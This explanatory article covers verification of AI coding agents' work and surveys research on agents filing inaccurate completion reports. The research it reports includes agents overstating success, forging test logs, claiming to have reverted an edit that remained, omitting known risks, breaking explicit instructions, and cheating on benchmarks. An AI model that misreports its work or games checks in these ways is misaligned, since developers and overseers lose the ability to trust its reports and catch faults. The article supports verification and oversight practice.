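# Designing verification into AI-assisted software engineering

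## What a coding agent does and why its report carries weight

A coding agent is an AI model that edits files, runs commands and uses other tools to carry out a software task. Well-known examples include Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot. A developer describes the task in ordinary language, and the agent works for minutes or hours and writes an account of what it did and what it established, called a work report. A completion claim is a statement in the report that all or part of the task is done or works. Before anyone relies on the new code, a person or an automated system has to decide whether it meets its requirements, and can base that decision on the agent's report or on other evidence.

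*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer whose program kept failing with errors about missing database tables. The developer asked a coding agent to repair the database setup. The agent added calls to a routine meant to create the tables and wrote, "This ensures tables exist before the checkpoint and shadow indexers try to query them." (The indexers are parts of the program that read the tables.) The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent went back to its routine and found the fault only after the developer complained. The routine processed the setup instructions, written in the database language SQL, in chunks and discarded any chunk that began with a comment. Because every chunk began with a comment, it discarded them all.

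The agent had made real edits, and anyone who glanced at the changed files would have seen new calls in sensible places, but its claim about their effect was false. The conversation comes from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who chose to publish their logs. These developers are early adopters working on public code, so their habits may differ from those of developers at a bank.

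### From request to deployment

A language model on its own only produces text, so it can suggest a command but cannot run one. To act, it needs a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools and controls its steps and when its work is accepted. *Components of A Coding Agent*, by the machine-learning author Raschka, explains that the model requests an action from a permitted list, such as reading a file or running a shell command. The harness first checks whether the tool is known, whether the arguments are valid, whether the user needs to approve the action, and whether the file is inside the project folder. If the request passes, the harness runs it and returns the output to the model, which picks its next action.

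Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example instruction "fix the failing tests." Automated tests are small programs that run parts of the software and compare the results with expected ones, and a project's collection of them is its test suite. The agent might run the suite, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the suite again. Each result informs the next step, and the loop continues until the model outputs no more action requests or the harness ends the session.

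The edits then have to reach the shared copy of the code. The agent records them as a commit, a saved and labelled set of changes in the project's history. It usually puts the commit on a branch, a separate line of history that leaves the main version unchanged. A pull request is a proposal to merge the branch into the main version. Reviewers see the diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code, next to a description the agent may have written. On many projects, opening a pull request starts continuous integration, a service that automatically builds the software with the proposed change and runs the test suite. The last step is deployment, which installs a version on the machines that serve users.

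Some agents go through much of this unattended. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes a hosted agent that a developer can assign to an issue (a ticket for a bug or a wanted feature). The agent works in the background for at most 59 minutes per session, in its own temporary environment, and runs tests there. According to GitHub's *Research, plan, and iterate on code changes with Copilot cloud agent*, in sessions on GitHub's site the agent leaves its changes on a branch until the developer asks for a pull request, which the developer can do in the first prompt.

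All these steps alter the system state, which is the actual condition of the files, repositories, databases and running services, regardless of what anyone says about them. Some changes are easy to undo. For example, Claude Code copies each file before editing it, so the user can restore the earlier version. Anthropic warns that Claude Code cannot do the same for databases, outside services or deployments. A mistaken belief about what the agent did is hardest to correct in those cases.

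The harness normally keeps a log as well. The recorded sequence of an agent's messages, commands and tool results is its trajectory, which Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, write as

τ = ⟨u₀, (m₁, c₁, o₁), …, (m_k, c_k, o_k), m_final⟩

Here u₀ is the user's request. Each of the k rounds contains the agent's messages (m), its tool calls (c) and the observations (o) that the tools returned. The closing message, m_final, summarises the work and the checks on it. The notation is useful because it separates the agent's intentions, assumptions and claims, which are in m, from the test output, error messages and file contents in o. A final diff omits both and shows only the code that survived, without the failed attempts or the tests that the agent ran along the way.

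Luo and colleagues give an example of how the two slots can be used. An agent was extending cattrs, a Python library that converts plain data into typed objects, and wrote in a message that its new conversion path would still use any custom converters that developers had registered. A separate AI reviewer tested that assumption by registering a converter that always produces 999 and running the new path on the value 1. The result was 1, so the new path had bypassed the converter. The agent's message was useful because it gave the reviewer a specific claim to test, but only the run was evidence of whether the claim was true.

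### Why the report replaced direct observation

The volume of an agent's work makes it unattractive for a developer to follow the trajectory as it unfolds, though this is possible in principle. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Each prompt led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output on average, and sometimes to more than a hundred actions. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as done) but only about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). In 41% of the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, the agent wrote practically all the committed code.

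Developers also rarely watch a coding agent work, according to interviews with 17 experienced users in July and August 2025 (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*). One said, "The only thing that matters is the end: what did you do?" The users reviewed the work afterwards, and many took shortcuts. They assumed the agent had done what its plan described, relied on passing tests instead of reading the code, or skimmed the agent's summary of its changes.

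Seventeen interviews, twelve of them at one company, cannot establish how common these habits are. The participants also delegated fairly small tasks, which made it less risky to leave the work unchecked, and one of them insisted on reading and approving every line. Users don't generally accept whatever an agent does, either. In the sessions from Baumann and colleagues, they corrected, rejected or interrupted the agent in about half of all turns. But a person has to notice a problem before objecting to it. The developer with the missing tables noticed because the server failed again on restart, and many faults are less obvious.

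Asking the agent to double-check its work adds evidence to the trajectory only if the agent responds by running something new. If it merely offers reassurance, the developer just gets a longer work report. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) describes a sample of experienced developers in which the types of user who asked for double-checks most often also did the least testing themselves.

Other agents read these reports too. A new Claude Code session starts without the earlier conversation, and when an agent delegates part of a job to a subagent, a helper with a separate context, it normally gets back only a summary. An Anthropic engineering post describes a harness for long projects that clears the context entirely and starts a fresh agent from a structured handoff note. In the experiments in *The Handoff Tax* (2026), one model is told to summarise the work for an agent "with no access to this conversation",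 and the harness then replaces the whole conversation with the task and that summary. The successor can still inspect the files, but it has to rely on the summary to know what its predecessor tried, tested and ruled out.

A successor agent has good reason to use its predecessor's report. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted coding agents partway through real repository tasks, froze the files, and let another agent take over with varying amounts of information. When the model Qwen took over from another Qwen run with only the files, it needed a median of 99 recorded steps, compared with 53 to 55 with the predecessor's notes and 41 with the full log. Gains in the number of tasks solved were smaller and less consistent, so the notes mostly saved effort. One sentence in the successors' prompts presented the notes as historical evidence to check against the repository, not as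 truth.

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) froze agents just after they had written something to a database. They then independently varied whether the write was really in the database and whether the tool's receipt in the agent's history reported success or failure, and had another run continue the task. When the write was missing, a receipt reporting success rather than failure cut the share of completed tasks from 45% to 28%. When the write was present, the same receipt raised it from 38% to 49%. These receipts were tool outputs, not work reports, so the figures do not carry over directly. But they show that agents act on what their history contains, completing more tasks when it matches the database and fewer when it does not.

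Yang and colleagues add that a false claim that survives the first review may never be checked again, because whoever continues the work reads the report without retracing the actions behind it. False or unsupported claims were also common, appearing in 37% of the 435 reports they sampled.

### Claim, evidence, state and purpose

In the database case, it is easy to confuse the agent's claim, the evidence for it, the state of the system, and what the user wanted. The agent claimed that the tables would exist before the indexers looked for them. The new calls in the code were good evidence that the agent had connected a routine to the startup sequence, but not that the routine created anything. The database did not contain the tables. The user wanted a working server, and the tables were only part of that.

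Any two of these can agree while the others differ. A claim can be true although nobody has tested it, and sound evidence can concern something else. Pakhomov and colleagues report 393 benchmark runs in which an agent declared its task done while the environment held a wrong value that a tool had earlier confirmed as set. The confirmation was accurate evidence that the write had completed, but the task required the correct value.

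Software engineers distinguish verification from validation because a system can be in the required state without serving the user's purpose. Verification compares the work with its stated requirements. Validation checks whether the result does what its users need, which the requirements may describe badly. If the agent had repaired its routine so that it deleted and rebuilt every table at each start, the routine would meet the requirement "the tables exist at startup", but the developer would lose all stored data with each restart. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) ties the reliability of a coding agent to whether the code produces the outcome the user wanted. Verification is easier to automate, because a program can compare a result with a written condition but not with a need that nobody wrote down.

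A verifier is any program, model or person that decides whether work meets its requirements. It can be wrong in two ways:

| | The work is right | The work is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | Correct acceptance | False acceptance |
| Verifier rejects | False rejection | Correct rejection |

If the developer had merged the database repair based on the agent's statement, that would have been a false acceptance. A false rejection could happen if a check looked for the tables one second after a restart, when a healthy server needs five seconds to create them. The check would fail a correct repair, and the agent might then change code that was already correct.

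A verifier's rate of false acceptances or false rejections means little on its own, because it can avoid the first by rejecting everything and the second by accepting everything. Which error deserves more effort to prevent depends on what the work is for. Some developers who spoke to Dhanorkar and colleagues let agents run almost unchecked on throwaway prototypes, where a false acceptance leads to an awkward demonstration, but reviewed changes to large existing systems much more strictly.

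Anyone who builds a workflow around coding agents therefore has to guard against false completion claims without rejecting too much good work or spending more time or money on checks than the agent saves. A more contentious question is whether difficulty in verifying work is itself a fault in the system's design. The missing tables suggest that it can be. The setup routine silently discarded its instructions. If it had stopped with an error whenever it found nothing to execute, the first run would have revealed the fault, and the developer would not have needed to judge the agent's sentence. The equivalent is less obvious for a confusing screen layout or a defect that appears only under heavy traffic.

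## Kinds of false completion claim and how common they are

A completion claim is false if it misdescribes the state of the work at the time the agent wrote it. For example, the feature did not work, the tests did not pass, or the fix was not in the pull request. A claim is unsupported if it goes beyond what the agent observed. An agent that never started a program has no basis for writing "the program starts normally", even if the program does start. Yang and colleagues call both kinds unfaithful and count them together, since both give the reader unjustified confidence.

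### Lies, mistakes, omissions and cheating

A false claim is a lie only if the speaker believes it to be false and wants the listener to believe it. If the speaker believes the claim, it is an honest mistake. A report has an omission if it leaves out something the reader needed, even if every sentence in it is true. An agent cheats when it gets its work past a check without doing the task, for example by copying the expected answers out of a test file. It may then disclose this or present the result as real work.

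Comparing the agent's report with the log of its tool calls settles some of these questions because, as *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) points out, the agent does not write that log. A reader can see that the agent never ran the tests it reported as passing, that it left a crash out of the report, or that it rewrote a test to make it pass. But the log does not contain the agent's beliefs, if it has any, so a lie and an honest mistake can leave identical logs. If the harness also saves the model's reasoning, a line such as "I'll just say it works" would be strong evidence of a lie, though the absence of such a line would prove little.

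Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, therefore define their categories by what the agent wrote. They confirmed 547 safety failures among the issues that users of coding tools had filed on GitHub. In 86 of them the agent claimed, without evidence, to have done or investigated something, which the authors label deception. In 53 it forged evidence, such as a fake test log, and in 50 it presented flawed or unverified work with great confidence. (One incident could count under several labels.)

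In one of these incidents, a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 not to modify any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway. It then reported that it had undone the edit and that a comparison of the files showed no changes, although the edit was still there. Al Hasan and Biswas state that words such as "deception" describe the model's output, not its intent.

Sometimes researchers cannot determine even whether a claim was true. Of 395 claims that users had challenged, Yang and colleagues left 56 unclassified because the logs did not show the state of the work at the time. A log contains commands and their output but not a copy of the machine, so nobody can rebuild the original environment from it.

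### What agents get wrong

To study real false claims, Yang and colleagues started with passages in SWE-chat, the public session collection, that an earlier study had marked as inaccurate self-reporting. They kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the problem. Because a model may give in to a user who is wrong, they also compared each claim with the log. Two of the researchers independently sorted the 339 claims that the logs could confirm or refute.

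| Category | What goes wrong | Claims | Share of 339 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | The report claims more than the work achieved | 235 | 69.3% |
| Misreported observations | The report gives a wrong number, action or check result | 45 | 13.3% |
| Faulty technical explanations | The report asserts an unproven cause or a wrong rule about how software behaves | 42 | 12.4% |
| Misattributed evidence | The report credits real work or results to the wrong source, component or version | 28 | 8.3% |

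The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to several categories.

When an agent overstates its success, the most common reason is that part of the job is missing (110 claims). In one case, a user wanted a dropdown list for choosing domains. The agent updated one form and the server code behind it, the project built without errors, and the agent reported, "All changes are in place." But the controls for adding and editing entries on the same page still used plain text boxes.

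In another 71 claims, the work failed under a condition that the agent had said it would handle. One agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. But the search page always requested 100 results, so the new default never applied. In a further 56 claims, the agent treated an intermediate step as proof of the final effect. The missing database tables are one example. In another, a plugin started in 19 milliseconds when the agent tested it with a stand-in for the real program. The agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

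Misreported observations are often simpler. One agent created four to-do files in a folder that already held six and reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14. In a case of faulty explanation, an agent claimed that a message was missing because a tool called Fractor does not print "Fractor is done!" in its trial mode. The user produced a trial run that contained the message. In a case of misattributed evidence, a user wanted error messages to appear on a particular card in the interface. The agent edited a list on the settings page and reported that the card would now show them. Misattributed evidence also includes fixes that the agent credited to the wrong version of the code.

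In nearly all these examples the agent did real work. Only 13 of the 339 claims (3.8%) misstated whether or when an action took place or what it changed. The GitHub incidents are quite different, probably because people file public complaints about the worst behaviour they encounter. Of those 547 incidents, 86 (15.7%) involved an unsupported claim to have acted or investigated. Because the work was usually real, a quick look at the evidence can miss a false claim. A reviewer who confirmed that the agent edited files and that the build passed would have accepted the dropdown, the search limit and the plugin.

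These shares count only the false claims that somebody noticed. A user can see that a server still fails but may never learn that an explanation of the failure was wrong, so the true share of faulty explanations could well be higher.

### How many reports contain a false claim

To estimate how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues randomly sampled 500 SWE-chat sessions and took at most one work report from each, which left 435 usable reports. One author checked the claims against the logs and another verified the results. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the evidence contradicted it or if an identifiable part of it went beyond what the logs established. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful.

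By this standard, 162 reports, or 37.24%, contained at least one unfaithful claim. Sixty-two had exactly one, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more. Only about one in five individual claims was unfaithful (roughly 480 of 2,356, calculated from the automated detector's published accuracy figures). But a report typically makes several claims, so the chance that all of them hold is much lower than the chance that a given one does.

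The errors also vary in importance. A report counts as unfaithful whether the error is a miscounted to-do list or a missing feature, so the 37% doesn't measure how many reports would lead a developer to accept broken work.

Yang and colleagues present the figure as a description of their sample, not an estimate for all of SWE-chat. They excluded claims they could not resolve, which may make the count too low. They took only one report per session, so reports from busy sessions were less likely to be selected. The collection may also be missing sessions that developers abandoned. The result has not been tested on private company code, which has its own tools and release procedures.

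After a user challenged a claim, dealing with the problem took an average of 4.29 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.57 minutes, but a tenth of cases took more than 32 minutes. Even a small error can spread. In the case of the miscounted to-do list, the agent had copied the wrong total into a project file, so it had to correct the file and deliver the correction in a pull request.

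The minutes only approximate the time lost to false reporting. They cover the agent's responses and tool runs, but not the time the user spent reading, testing and typing. They also include finishing missing work, which someone would have had to do even after an honest report. There is no comparison group in which the agent made the same error and admitted it at once.

A language model labelled 40% of users' messages in these cases as expressing dissatisfaction, compared with 18% of messages from other sessions. Some of this dissatisfaction may be annoyance at software that still did not work.

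### A growing share of a shrinking problem

These passages come from a much larger earlier study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, including several thousand from SWE-chat. It looked for misalignment, which it defines as a breakdown between developer and agent that becomes visible when the developer objects or corrects the agent. A language model extracted the episodes and a second pass removed those without enough evidence, leaving 16,118. Two human experts judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine.

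Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 22.58% of the episodes. Only violations of explicit instructions (38%) and misreadings of what the developer wanted (27%) were more common. In over a quarter of the episodes with inaccurate self-reporting, the agent also broke an explicit instruction, typically by reporting that it had met a condition when it visibly had not.

The 22.58% figure cannot confirm or contradict the 37.24% figure because it is a share of complaints, not of reports, and excludes false claims that no developer noticed. The two studies also share data.

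Inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, but this is weak evidence that agents became less honest. The number of episodes per user turn fell over the same period, so a larger share need not mean more false reports. Sessions in command-line tools such as Claude Code also became more common in the data, and inaccurate self-reporting makes up more of the episodes there (27%) than in code editors such as Cursor (20%). When Tang and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, the share still rose in each, but neither rise was statistically significant. Much of the growth could therefore come from developers switching tools.

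### Failures that agents present as successes

Another way to measure the problem is to count how often an agent claims success on tasks it failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measures this on two benchmarks where a program checks the final state of a database, independently of the agent's account. One of them, tau2-bench, simulates customer service. In a typical false success, an airline agent tells a customer that a refund has gone through when the database has no record of it.

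False claims of success made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom. They were a smaller share of all runs, because most runs succeeded. Of 9,876 runs, 1,730 failed, and 616 of those ended in a false claim of success. That is about 6% of all runs, with a rate of about 10% in the airline and retail tasks and 0.4% in telecom.

In telecom, the simulated customer can also see and change the state of the system, for example on a phone that needs repair. If an agent falsely announces success, the customer may reply at once that nothing has changed. Advani treats this as a hypothesis for the difference, and the 3% rests on just 15 cases in a single domain, whose tasks also differ from those in the other domains. If the hypothesis is right, giving a second party a view of the system would be a powerful remedy.

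The second benchmark, AppWorld, gives coding agents tasks in simulated email, shopping and music apps. The agent ends its run by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so nobody has to interpret its wording. Among failed runs with such a status, agents wrote "success" in 75.8%. This figure needs even more caution because Advani left out two agent designs that always write "success" and 3,120 runs that ended without any status. The models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3, also date from before 2025 and are far weaker than those developers now use. Still, the result shows that agents also make false claims of success outside customer-service conversations.

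*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In this benchmark, coding agents build or improve other AI agents to a written specification. The researchers compared 61 final reports with the trajectories, the delivered files and the feedback the agents received while working. They counted a report as unsupported only if these records contradicted it, not merely because the work failed the benchmark's hidden cases.

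The records contradicted nine of the 40 reports that claimed completion. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that the final version of its program produced the required output on both practice cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. In another, Qwen3.6 wrote that its web-research agent was complete and all the citations worked, one round after it received feedback that none of the citations matched.

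The other 21 reports were of partial completion or failure, and the records contradicted none of them. If this asymmetry holds, a harness can usually accept reports of failure and focus on checking claims of success. However, zero errors in only 21 reports is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 13%. A harness that rewarded reports of failure might also start to receive false ones.

### What reports leave out

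In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what agents left out of their reports, rather than errors in what they wrote. The agents worked on 37 repair tasks from real Python projects in four stages: investigate, fix, test, and assess the remaining risks. A language model then extracted facts such as failed attempts, assumptions and open risks from the full record of each stage, and turned them into 4,799 usable questions. One AI reader answered the questions using only the agent's reports and the user's instructions, and another used the full record.

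The reader with the full record scored 92.7%, and the reader with only the reports scored 52.0%. The working agents still had the information, since they scored 93.6% when the researchers asked them the questions directly. Even in the 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed the fix, the gap was still 34.8 percentage points at the end, right after the risk-assessment stage.

In one repair to Django, a framework for building websites, the agent noticed a compatibility risk. On sites with certain custom user accounts, someone who changed their password and then used another device could get a server error instead of being logged out normally. The agent's progress reports did not convey this risk, so a developer reading them would have had no reason to ask about it.

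A good report leaves some questions about an agent's work unanswered, so the 40.7-point gap does not measure how much agents wrongly omit. Xu and colleagues therefore had two language models pick out the questions that matter for supervising the agent, and the gap on those questions was still about 35 points. But models also wrote the questions and did much of the grading. The 37 tasks were also not a random sample, and few of them were difficult.

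Two human annotators reviewed a sample of the facts that the report reader had missed. They estimated that in 55% to 59% of cases the report mentioned the matter but gave too little detail to answer the question. Just adding a mention where detail was lacking did not improve the scores. Rewriting the reports at the same length with access to the full record raised scores by about eight points, so reports could include some of the missing information without getting longer.

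### Cheating is a separate quantity

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published a tracker of how often AI models cheat, meaning that they exploit a loophole to score well without completing the task. Across 25 scenarios, the rates in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* range from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%.

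Agents that rarely cheat can still give inaccurate reports. The agent that overlooked the text boxes on the domain page made a false report without exploiting any loophole. The two problems overlap when an agent cheats and then presents the result as real work.

Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 has a cheating rate of 11%, the next-lowest model 39%, and Grok 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Anthropic's model cheated far less than Grok on both tests, but these rates do not predict how often a model will cheat in a particular company's workflow.

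### Why agents make false claims

The cause is often unclear from session logs. Tang and colleagues used a language model to assign causes, and it labelled 48% of the self-reporting episodes they analysed "cannot determine". Its cause labels were also among its least reliable, matching those of human experts 72% of the time.

The best-known explanation for false completion claims is that training rewards work that looks finished. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that score well more likely. A program can score code by running tests, but scoring a report requires comparing it with everything the agent did. Tang and colleagues suggest that rewards may therefore favour correct code and completion-oriented answers over honest reports. Mantas Mazeika, a researcher on CheatBench, similarly told IT Brew that rewarding a measurable result also rewards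 cheating, such as finding a hidden answer key, and that training may inadvertently teach models to hide the cheating from monitors.

The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it properly for work reports. Tang and colleagues found that coding errors fell as a share of problems while false reports rose, which is what one would expect if training improved only what it measured. But the rise is statistically uncertain once one separates the tools. Yang and colleagues cite a closer example, in which Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that learned to predict the output of tools, began to insert assurances of success into its predictions. This raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate. The example shows that training against a judge can produce unwarranted claims of success, although the model was simulating an environment, not reporting on its own work.

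Differences between models also suggest that training matters. In Advani's customer-service tasks, the share of failures that models presented as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The tendency is therefore not a fixed property of language models. However, the comparison is imperfect because the models failed on different tasks, and it does not show which part of training is responsible. Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out its reasoning before it answers, but this did not ensure that it checked its work. Advani found that its reasoning in the false successes contained arguments that the action should have worked, but no check of whether it had.

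A more immediate cause is that agents infer success from too little evidence. This is well documented because the logs record what an agent ran before it wrote its claim. In four of the six unsupported reports about newly built agents in AgentSWE, the code that the reporting agent vouched for had never run in its final form. The 56 claims in which agents treated an intermediate step as proof follow the same pattern.

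But doing too little work cannot fully explain false completion claims. On the easiest AppWorld tasks, agents that falsely claimed success averaged 23 calls to the apps, while agents that admitted failure averaged 37. On the hardest tasks, the averages were 51 and 34. A lack of evidence explains why an agent does not know whether its work succeeded, but not why it writes "done" instead of "not tested".

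Yang and colleagues propose an experiment that could distinguish between these explanations. It would train agents with feedback on individual claims, keep the tasks fixed, and measure whether the reports become more accurate. They expect two complications. An agent that loses reward only for false claims can avoid the penalty by claiming almost nothing, and an agent trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it.

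## Checking the state of the system instead of the report

Training may eventually make work reports more accurate, but a developer who has to accept or reject a change today can check the system itself. In the case of the missing database tables, a query listing the tables after a restart would have exposed the fault in seconds. Such a query is a state check, which compares the system's actual state with a success condition set before the work began and does not rely on the agent's report.

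### The three conditions

Many checks inspect only a proxy for the system's state. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness for desktop tasks in which a separate checker inspects the result before the agent may finish. In one task, the agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. A file in the Downloads folder contained all 14, but the calendar's data store contained only eight. A check of the file would have passed, but the checker read the data store and rejected the work. Screenshots can also mislead, since a spreadsheet cell can show the same total whether it holds a formula or a typed number.

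The success condition has to be written before the agent starts work, because a condition written afterwards tends to describe whatever the agent produced. An agent that has just added calls to the startup code would check that the calls are there. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an AI model writes the check from the task and the starting state, before anyone has attempted the task. The system then tries the check on a result known to be wrong, such as the untouched starting state. If that result passes, the model has to write a new check. A developer can do the same by hand and run the check for the tables before the repair. If it already passes, it cannot show that the repair did anything.

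A condition set early may reject correct work, because its author cannot foresee every correct solution. When coding agents wrote checks for Zhang and colleagues, most of the checks' mistakes were of this kind. In their instructions, the researchers therefore ask for the loosest check that still separates right from wrong, such as one that tests the type of an error but not its exact wording.

The third condition excludes the agent's account as evidence. An agent can write "the booking is canceled" without canceling anything, so *Veritas* gives the database precedence over the agent's messages when both are relevant to a requirement. Evdokimova, a product manager at Explyt, which sells a coding agent, warns that an agent may also paste what looks like command output into its report. Because the model wrote that text too, she runs the command again or reads the raw tool result.

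A checker can still use a report to decide where to look, but the report can mislead it. An agent that mistakenly believed its calendar import had worked might well point to the complete file in Downloads. The *StateAct* checker never receives the agent's messages, so it has to find the requested result itself, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent created.

### A small experiment with browser agents

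In 2026 a developer published an experiment that meets all three conditions. A browser agent carried out simple web tasks, such as logging in or deleting items. When it stopped, the harness checked the page against a success condition that the developer had set before the run and never shown to the agent. For the login task, the page had to show a "Logout" link. Two models each attempted four tasks 20 times, for a total of 160 runs.

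The agents succeeded in 64 runs, failed but reported success in 91, and ran out of steps before reaching a conclusion in the other five. No agent reported that it had failed, so someone who read only the reports would have seen no sign of a problem.

The agents could report failure. In separate runs, the developer cut off the session partway through by clearing the browser's cookies and reloading the page. One of the two models, Mistral Small, noticed that the login page was back and reported honestly in 18 of 20 runs. An obvious failure may be easier to report, which would also fit Advani's finding that only 3% of telecom failures ended in a false claim of success.

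Runs with an older model, Llama 3.3, show why the check has to come after the agent's last action. The model failed 34 of 89 login runs. In a typical failure, it logged in correctly, noted that the "Logout" link proved it had succeeded, clicked the link, and reported success from the logged-out page. A check just before that click would have passed.

This is weak evidence about agents in general. One person designed, ran and checked everything, and nobody else has repeated it. The models are far weaker than the coding agents developers now use. The results also depended heavily on the task. Both main models logged in every time but failed almost every run of a counting task. The company that hosted Llama 3.3 has since withdrawn it, so nobody can rerun that part on the same service.

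### Why intermediate checks cannot replace the last one

The theory behind state checks is older than coding agents. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) describes a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. Computer A reads the file from its disk and splits it into packets. The network carries the packets to computer B, which reassembles the file and writes it to its disk. Any of these steps can damage the file. The disk can return wrong data, the software can miscopy data, the hardware can malfunction briefly, the network can lose or alter a packet, and either computer can crash partway through.

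A perfectly reliable network would remove one threat, but the copying program would still have to guard against all the others. Saltzer and his co-authors therefore put the check at the end. Computer B reads the finished copy back from its disk and calculates a checksum, a short number that almost certainly changes if the contents change. Computer A compares it with the checksum of the original, and if they differ, the program tries again. This comparison covers every threat on the list, as well as faults that nobody thought of. Their general claim, the end-to-end argument, is that only the application at the end points has the information needed to implement such a guarantee completely.

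"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a network at MIT that verified a checksum each time a packet travelled from one gateway computer to the next. Programmers assumed that this made transmission reliable, but nothing protected the data while it sat in a gateway's memory. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes, and the checks between gateways could still pass. Over time, the fault corrupted source files of an operating system, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old printouts.

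A delivery receipt has the same limit. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, confirmed each message that reached its destination computer. This was of little use to applications, which needed to know whether the other program had acted on the message. A coding agent's tool results are often similar receipts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a practitioner's monograph, recommends that evidence of completion come from a tool response, a commit identifier, a verifier's result or an independent reading of the state, rather than the agent's own progress notes. These vary in strength. A tool response may show only that an action ran, or it may correctly confirm a wrong value, as in the runs that Pakhomov and colleagues examined. Wang and colleagues note that a completed entry in a log of actions does not show that the files reached the intended state.

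*RUIBench* (2026) tested how feedback on single actions affects coding agents that control robots. The agents claimed completion in 87.5% of their failed attempts. Telling them which actions had failed lowered this only to 81.2%. Automatic retries lowered it to 75.0%, but the agents completed no more tasks. A separate AI judge that saw only the last images the agent had received recognised 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's, so the agents often already had the evidence they needed. They had made most of those claims without looking again. The test covered only 30 tasks, each run once, but the result is what one would expect from the end-to-end argument.

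Intermediate checks are still useful because they save time. If a network loses each packet with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *n* packets of a file arrive with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" uses a loss rate of one in a hundred. At that rate, a file of 100 packets arrives complete about 37% of the time and a file of 500 packets less than 1% of the time. A program that checked only at the end would keep resending long files, which resending single packets avoids. The compiler and the test suite save a coding agent time in a similar way, by catching many faults within seconds that would take far longer to find after deployment.

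Unlike a copied file, a software change usually has no original to serve as an exact standard for checking it, so somebody has to write down what the final state should be.

### One deployment, six claims

Suppose an online shop wants to stop charging for delivery on orders over €50. An agent changes the rule in `shipping.py`, and the change then moves in stages from the agent's workspace to customers. At each stage the agent could truthfully report progress, and a reader could easily take the report to mean more than it does.

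| Claim | What settles it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent edited the file | `git diff main -- shipping.py` shows the new rule | Whether the code works |
| The tests passed | A new test run after the last edit, with its exit code and the number of tests | Whether this version of the code is in any commit |
| The agent pushed the commit | `git ls-remote origin free-delivery` returns the commit's identifier | Whether the pull request uses this branch |
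| The pull request contains the commit | `gh pr view 214 --json state,headRefOid` shows an open pull request whose newest commit is this one | Whether anyone has merged and deployed it |
| The new build is running | A request to the shop's version page returns the identifier of the merged commit | Whether customers' requests reach this build and the rule is active |
| Customers get free delivery | A €60 test order on the public site shows no delivery charge | Whether the rule works for other baskets and countries |

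The exit code in the second row is a number that a program returns when it ends, with zero meaning success. Even if every test passes, the shop may still charge the wrong amount, because the tests may not cover that. The identifiers in the later rows are hashes, long strings that Git, the program that records the project's history, calculates from the contents of each commit. A hash ties the evidence to one exact version, whereas a branch name such as `free-delivery` can point to a different commit an hour later.

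Some of these commands have similar alternatives that verify less. `git log origin/free-delivery` reads a local copy of the server's branch, which is only as recent as the last download, so Evdokimova first runs `git fetch` to update it. She also prints the current folder and branch before any other check, because a developer with several copies of a project can easily inspect the wrong one. If an agent names a commit that looks doubtful, she can run `git cat-file -e` followed by its hash to check whether the repository has ever held it.

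The hash to look for can change between the fourth and fifth claims, because many projects merge a pull request by combining its commits into a single new one with a new hash. A check that looks for the agent's original hash in the main version will then reject a change that is there. The harness should look up the hash that the merge produced and check that the version page shows it.

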